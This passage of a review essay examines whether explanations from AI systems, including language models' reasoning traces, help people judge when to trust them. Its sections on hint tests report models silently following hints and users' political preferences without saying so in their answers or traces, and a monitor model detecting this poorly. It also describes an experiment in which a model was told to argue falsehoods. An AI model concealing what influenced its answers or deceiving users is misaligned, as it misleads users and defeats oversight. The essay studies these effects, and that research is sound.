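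For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either a set of words that LIME picked out or a passage that one of the researchers chose. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Participants learned the right answer after every review, and those who only copied the model could not earn the bonuses for high accuracy.

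On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either the people or the model alone. With LIME's explanation of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either, and explanatory passages chosen by a person worked no better than the words LIME selected.

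The overall accuracy figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. Since the beer model was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, a gain of 2 percentage points on the first group would cancel a loss of about 10 points on the second. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better when the model was wrong than people who saw only its confidence.

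He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found a much larger effect in a study of 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants judged each of ten applications first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, and a third could request the same explanations from a scripted chatbot.

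| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% |

Both groups given explanations gave up correct answers far more often, and the difference was significant for each. In the first row, only the chatbot's advantage over plain advice was significant, and the differences in final accuracy could have been due to chance. A fourth group, which used a chatbot built on a language model, kept only 11 per cent of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so these rates are weak evidence about individuals, but the pattern across groups is clear.

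### Making people think first

This may happen because people form a general impression of how competent the system is instead of examining each explanation, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore tried cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think, as doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs do.

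In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI made suggestions, and 75 per cent of them were right. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

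| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with a wrong suggestion | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals with a right suggestion | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. But on the meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with no AI did far better than either group that had it. Forcing also seems to have led people to get a few more answers wrong when the suggestion was good, which is why the totals barely differ. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, and chance could explain that difference.

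Nobody in the experiment saw the suggestions without explanations. The experiment therefore shows that forcing people to think reduces overreliance on a system that provides explanations, but it doesn't show whether the explanations caused any of that overreliance.

The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort improved from 2 to 11 per cent correct on the stricter measure. The others improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier measure of removing the right ingredient.

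The apartment study offers some support for having people answer before they see the model. In its third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model. Those who were then shown how it worked corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. In the loan study, however, participants also answered first and still abandoned right answers. The dashboard group spent an average of 34 minutes on the study and the advice-only group 22, so hurrying does not fully explain the problem. People who answer first can compare their answer with the model's, but they still have to judge which is right.

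### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, more or less deliberately, whether an explanation is worth checking. If checking is about as much work as doing the task, they skip it and accept the AI's answer. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. For example, finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly see whether a route drawn on it crosses a wall.

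A simple calculation shows what this account implies. Suppose a user can either accept the model's answer or check the explanation first. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · d · r · V > C + p · f · V

Here p is the probability that the model is right, V is the value of a right answer and C is the cost of checking. If the model is wrong, d is the chance that a check exposes the error, and r is the chance that the user then finds the right answer. The last term covers false alarms, and f is the chance that checking leads the user to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

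Suppose a right answer is worth $1, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, d and r are both 0.9, and f is 0.01. Checking is then worthwhile if it costs less than about 15 cents. If explanations for wrong answers look as convincing as those for right ones, d might be only 0.1, and checking is worth about 1 cent. Checking also loses value as the model improves. With d back at 0.9 and a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, it is worth less than a cent. A user who stops reading a very accurate model's explanations may therefore be acting sensibly, unless a single error is very costly.

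The best result for explanations comes from a factory where workers could easily check the model's output. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers at Siemens inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All the workers saw a quality score from the model and a reference picture of a faultless product, and one group also saw a heatmap of where a defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both experiments measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a person's accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and on cases without one.

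| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Heatmaps improved the factory workers' decisions both when the model was right and when it was wrong, which is what appropriate trust requires. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent, and 73 per cent of the workers with heatmaps beat it. They took about five seconds per image, no longer than the workers without heatmaps.

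The heatmap probably helped by showing workers where to look. They could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the reference picture, and if the two matched, the alarm was false. They didn't need to understand how the model works, so a heatmap that revealed little about the network's reasoning might have been just as useful for catching defects if it highlighted the right component.

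### Experiments with clinicians

The radiologists also became more accurate with heatmaps. Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions, so all of the improvement came from X-rays without lesions, where the published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 68 to 77 per cent. Fewer false alarms spare healthy patients further tests. But the radiologists accepted more of the model's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones, so they did not get better at telling when it was wrong. They had no picture of the same chest in perfect health to compare with, which made a highlighted area much harder to check than a component on a circuit board.

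Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the effects of systematic model errors. They showed 457 clinicians chest X-rays and descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one that, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

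| | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy substantially, and heatmaps showing which areas the model had relied on recovered only about 2 percentage points of the loss, a difference that could have been due to chance. This was a fair test of the central claim for explainable AI, because the model was using a shortcut and the users were professionals.

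*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing them were wrong.

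The review reports positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly. This count probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, and the predictions alone account for 5.2 of those 6 points. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias.

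Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they do, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

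Evidence from everyday practice is even scarcer. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients during their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. Another study of clinical use, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. According to the review, the setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation may account for the difference. Two studies are too few to tell which of these mattered.

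### Trust in surveys and trust in practice

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which they call moderate, between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations produce appropriate trust. Sixty of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, which usually measure trust in a system in general. The correlation is equally positive whether an explanation makes people trust right outputs more or wrong outputs more. In the meal experiment, participants who said they trusted the AI more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. Choosing designs there for their high trust ratings would have let the most errors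 through.

The house-price experiment of Röber and colleagues measured reliance through participants' behaviour. Each group saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with intervals. The model accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in prices of new houses. Participants saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Only the interval group came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. The other two groups showed smaller improvements, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that intervals are the best kind.

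None of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's estimate for a new house. In the last part of the experiment, participants chose for each house whether to use their own estimate or the model's, without first seeing the model's. The interval group chose the model's estimate significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

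Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so choosing the model more often probably helped them. But Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the additional trust was warranted, because they never varied the model's accuracy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

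### Why the results differ

An explanation can help users notice a model's errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong. In the logic task, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, in the same tone and at the same length, so the model's wrong answers came with plausible arguments too. Highlighted words have a milder version of this problem, because most reviews contain both praise and complaints. A method that highlights words supporting the model's answer will usually find some, even when that answer is wrong.

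One possible remedy is to show people the evidence for another answer too. Bansal and colleagues did this for the model's least confident answers, also highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer. People agreed with the model less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. The medical review is more favourable to this approach. It describes two studies as reducing the acceptance of wrong predictions by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis, or similar past cases for comparison. However, the studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, and accuracy in the second rose only from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

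A visible sign of error helps only if people look for it. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could catch a mistake by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the rice was missing from the list for a plate of rice and vegetables. Most still followed the wrong suggestion. The factory workers, by contrast, were doing their usual job, in which they routinely compare products with a reference picture.

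Users must also know enough about the task to recognise a bad reason. Someone with no experience of lending can read that an applicant's income counted heavily, but has little basis for deciding whether it should have. Most of the book reviews that the model got wrong were ones that people judged correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and became more careful, which would explain why explanations did not mislead them on this task. Users need to be competent in the cases where the model fails, and the radiologists' results show that general expertise does not guarantee this.

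In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to recommend insulin doses for 40 patients and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 when clinicians saw the model's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and some of the overall improvement may have come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same patients in each condition and the conditions always came in the same order. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved the most.

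For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a combined score of accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases turned into harm. The junior clinicians, who had gained the most from good explanations, were also the most affected by the faulty ones. They had evidently read the explanations, since the content changed their decisions, but they could not tell that it made no medical sense.

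## Do language models' explanations of their own answers earn trust?

The faulty explanations that misled the junior clinicians made no medical sense, so a better-informed reader could have caught them. A language model's faulty explanations are harder to catch, because its explanations for wrong answers are usually as fluent and confident as those for right ones. Researchers built LIME and SHAP to explain models that produced no explanations themselves, but a language model produces one for any answer on request. The difficulty now is to find out whether the explanation is true and whether it helps anyone.

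Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three properties of an explanation: faithfulness to the model's computation, plausibility to readers, and utility in helping readers do what they are trying to do. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but these may not be faithful or useful.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

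A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the trace can influence the answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, often written by another model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries and hide the traces. A justification is an argument for an answer the model has already given, so it cannot have influenced that answer.

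Faithfulness matters most when readers can't verify an answer from the argument itself. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime. The trace might include failed divisions by 7, 11 and 13 before reaching 17 × 23 = 391, and a summary might leave those out. A justification might consist only of the multiplication, which would settle the question even if the model had originally guessed, because anyone can check it. No such check exists for deciding which of two applicants to interview. The justification may cite one applicant's experience when the name made the difference, and readers can't tell this from the justification.

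A model's reasoning trace comes before its answer but may not have produced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and others in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites a proposal by Levy and others to treat the trace as part of the model's working memory, which need not communicate anything to a reader.

### The hint test

The usual test of a trace's faithfulness has four steps.

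1. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, the hint is a remark from a user who suggests an answer but says they are not sure. If the model switches to that answer and the trace presents it as the result of working through the problem, the trace has left out something that probably influenced the answer. Turpin and others used such a test in 2023, and a team at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, both found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

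Newer results depend heavily on which text the researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model whose weights anyone can download.

| | Answer text mentions the hint | Answer text omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint was mentioned in about 88 per cent of the traces and about a third of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports almost the same averages. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models it tested, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of what the trace reveals, and a summary of the trace helps only if it keeps the relevant line.

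These figures overstate how often the traces acknowledge relying on the hint, because both studies searched for keywords and so counted traces that only repeated it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied a stricter standard by checking whether the trace states a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

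In one of their scenarios, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's political leanings. Sometimes the user's message contains this information and sometimes it arrives through a tool, such as a search of the user's files. It may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. If the model follows the user's preference in a share c of its answers, and the traces of a share v of those answers state the decision to do so, the share of all answers that follow the preference silently is

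c(1 − v)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of their traces mention it, then 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference without mentioning it in the trace.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest available. Every model stated the decision in its traces less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Silent following was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Models that work as agents get much of their information through tools, but most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, leaving no decision to report. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue.

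Gema and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect which answers had followed a preference. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the trace to the conversation and answer raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the preference came through a tool. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the difference between the two channels in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was at least partly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message.

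### What an incomplete trace is good for

Following a hint is easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything down, but it may need to write out intermediate results to finish a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and others and by Von Arx, which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. If so, hint tests provide little evidence about traces on hard problems, where the model has to write out its reasoning, and are more informative about quick judgements, such as which applicant sounds better.

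Even on easy tasks, an incomplete trace can be informative when it mentions an influence. Suppose an improper influence affects 30 of 100 answers, and traces mention it only when it had an effect. If it is mentioned in 88 per cent of the affected cases, a reader finds about 26 of the 30, and only about 4 of the other 74 answers are affected. If it is mentioned in 30 per cent of the affected cases, the reader finds 9, and 21 of the other 91 answers are affected. In the second case, the absence of a mention lowers the chance of improper influence only from 30 to 23 per cent.

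Developers can investigate a suspicious line in a trace by removing whatever it refers to and asking the question again. For most users, an explanation is useful if reading it improves their judgement of the answer.

### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

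| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided justifications make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The table does not support this for traces, since people who saw them accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. One-sided justifications raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4.

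The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for traces and 40.9 per cent for two-sided arguments. The same acceptance rates can be calculated from this measure. People with traces accepted 64.5 per cent of all answers, and half of all answers were wrong, so they accepted 0.645 × 0.419 / 0.5, or 54 per cent, of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's poor result to its limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups' knowledge should have been just as limited.

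Each rate in the second and third columns is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. The advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers, 47 per cent against 54, could easily be due to chance. The rise in accepted right answers from 60 to 75 per cent is more convincing, but still borderline because each person made several judgements and there were several groups to compare. The experiment provides some evidence that explanations helped people recognise right answers, but no clear evidence that any of them changed how often people accepted wrong ones.

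People who said they could not solve a question gained most from the traces. They judged 58.9 per cent of those answers correctly with a trace and 46.7 per cent without one, which is slightly below chance. People who said they knew the answer did better without a trace, judging 80.0 per cent correctly compared with 63.6 per cent with one, but this group was small.

Participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83.0 per cent of ratings favourable, and the traces did worst, with 56.5 per cent. But DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. Users' sense that they understand a model is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

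The unpopular traces may have been useful because they were unconvincing. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of the answers and were right in 66.7 per cent of their judgements. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent and were right in 55.8 per cent. The published rates imply that about 56 per cent of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45 per cent of those with helpful traces. If that difference is real, a muddled trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and rewriting it as a polished argument removes that evidence.

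### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In the first experiment, 27 master's students tried to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. The explanation was either text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from an image network.

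The explanations made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

A second experiment used similar puzzles and separate groups of 20 people, with an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability the model assigned to each option corrected 37.5 per cent. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance, and no kind of extra information made people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone.

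The third experiment used logic questions from the US law school admission test. It again had 20 people per group, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and a human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
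| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations scored 24 percentage points higher than those who saw only the answers, with 16 points coming from the right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from the wrong ones (0.4 × 20). They also beat the model's own accuracy of 60 per cent. This is the best result so far for a language model's explanations, and it is close to what DARPA wanted.

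The result also rests on ten questions, only four of which the model got wrong. If the explanations for those four happened to have obvious gaps, other questions might give a different result. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the improvement in error correction is statistically significant.

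Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than spatial ones, but acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations. Another possible reason is that readers can check a logical argument line by line against the passage it refers to, but have to translate a verbal account of a grid of shapes back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. The human explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and others, in which a researcher wrote an equally plausible argument for every possible answer. ChatGPT-5's arguments for its wrong answers may have been easier to fault.

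### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others each got one kind of help from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

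Part of this advantage may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the top diagnosis was right in 65 per cent. The researchers also looked at only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with the reasoning, 89.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 95.8 per cent with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. In another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

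The paper concludes that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4 per cent of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw only a diagnosis followed 25.0 to 30.6 per cent, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. For correct diagnoses, the figures were 91 to 94 per cent with the reasoning and 81 to 90 per cent without it. As in the exam experiment, the clearest change was that people accepted more correct answers, which is valuable when the adviser is good. Every group of radiologists was less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so most radiologists would have gained by following it more often.

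Doctors who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. GPT-4 erred on four cases with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list, so the groups were not judging the same mistakes, but the difference between the groups is large. This suggests that more alternatives do not always make people more critical. The list gave a brief argument for each diagnosis and none against, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give a false impression of completeness.

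### Explanations that can only persuade

For some predictions, the reader has no argument to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short list of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. An explanation could cite the student's study time or absences, but such facts cannot establish whether a particular student passed.

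None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and they slowed people down. About 30 per cent of participants outperformed the model when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23 per cent in the two persuasive groups, though this difference could be due to chance.

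Explanations are more useful when people can check the evidence they cite. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers and explanations from two systems, then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent, better than the 77.6 per cent they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the explanation cited specific clues in the question. The players could check whether those clues fitted because they still had the question in front of them.

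However, the players were not always drawn to the right features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI answer was correct, but the players' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotations and similar wording. Whether the explanation was grounded in evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. These are correlations, and explanations were seldom the stated reason for a change of mind. An observer who watched the recordings attributed 4.4 per cent of revised answers to explanations and 54.8 per cent to agreement between the AI systems.

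The players also got better at choosing between the systems. When the two disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75.0 per cent by the end. As play went on, they could see which systems had been right, so they could learn from that as well as from the explanations.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of conversation from the effect of learning the correct answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to state falsehoods. In the first four conversations, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the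 wrong answer every time. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still trusted the model.

The third experiment had 420 participants. The last question was one that each person had already answered correctly, with more confidence than any other, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some people had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

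| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations changed the minds of 42 per cent of people, and hints alone changed the minds of 17 per cent. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, people became much warier of an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, even after people had read bad arguments in four conversations. In an earlier experiment, which ended with a question people felt unsure about, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent of people and assistants that had always been right persuaded 90 per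 cent.

This was a severe test, because the model was trying to mislead people, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are usually unintended. The arguments still helped people somewhat in telling true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people who never learned the correct answers were persuaded 81 per cent of the time when the model argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. When people saw hints without arguments, true answers had no such advantage. People therefore resisted many of the bad arguments on questions where they felt confident. But rejecting an argument did not teach them to distrust the assistant, apparently because nobody had confirmed that they were right to reject it.

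Jones and colleagues point out that such confirmation is often missing outside the laboratory. People mostly consult language models about things they do not know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and even then a bad outcome may have other causes.

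## Could testing justify trust without explanation?

People who never learn whether a model's answers were right can still rely on someone else's tests. A hospital or regulator can run the model on thousands of cases with known answers and publish the results. If the results are good enough, users might reasonably trust the model without explanations of its outputs.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

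Medicine often relies on treatments that have been tested but not explained. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that did not work. London therefore thought it a mistake to prefer a less accurate model just because people can understand it.

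Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, including tests at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. In the same year, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks and validation, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the record of similar systems, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma added that a doctor needs more than a reliable output to justify acting on it.

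*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, turns this approach into seven questions: which decision the tool changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, what exactly the model predicts, what they compared it with, how it performs on outcomes that matter, what happens when it is wrong, and who is accountable. None requires knowing how the model works. The third might have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia study, because the models predicted death in hospital, while the doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home.

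Most models don't meet the standard set by drug testing. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while an accuracy test usually measures only whether a model's outputs match existing records. The pneumonia network passed an accuracy test, but a trial in which doctors followed its advice could have revealed the danger to patients with asthma. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas developers regularly retrain models. Even two versions of a model with the same test score can behave differently on new equipment.

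Monitoring after release can catch some problems the original tests missed, as it does for drugs. But it depends on finding out later what the right answers were. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it may not notice that its model wrongly rejects a group of good customers.

### Verification in place of explanation

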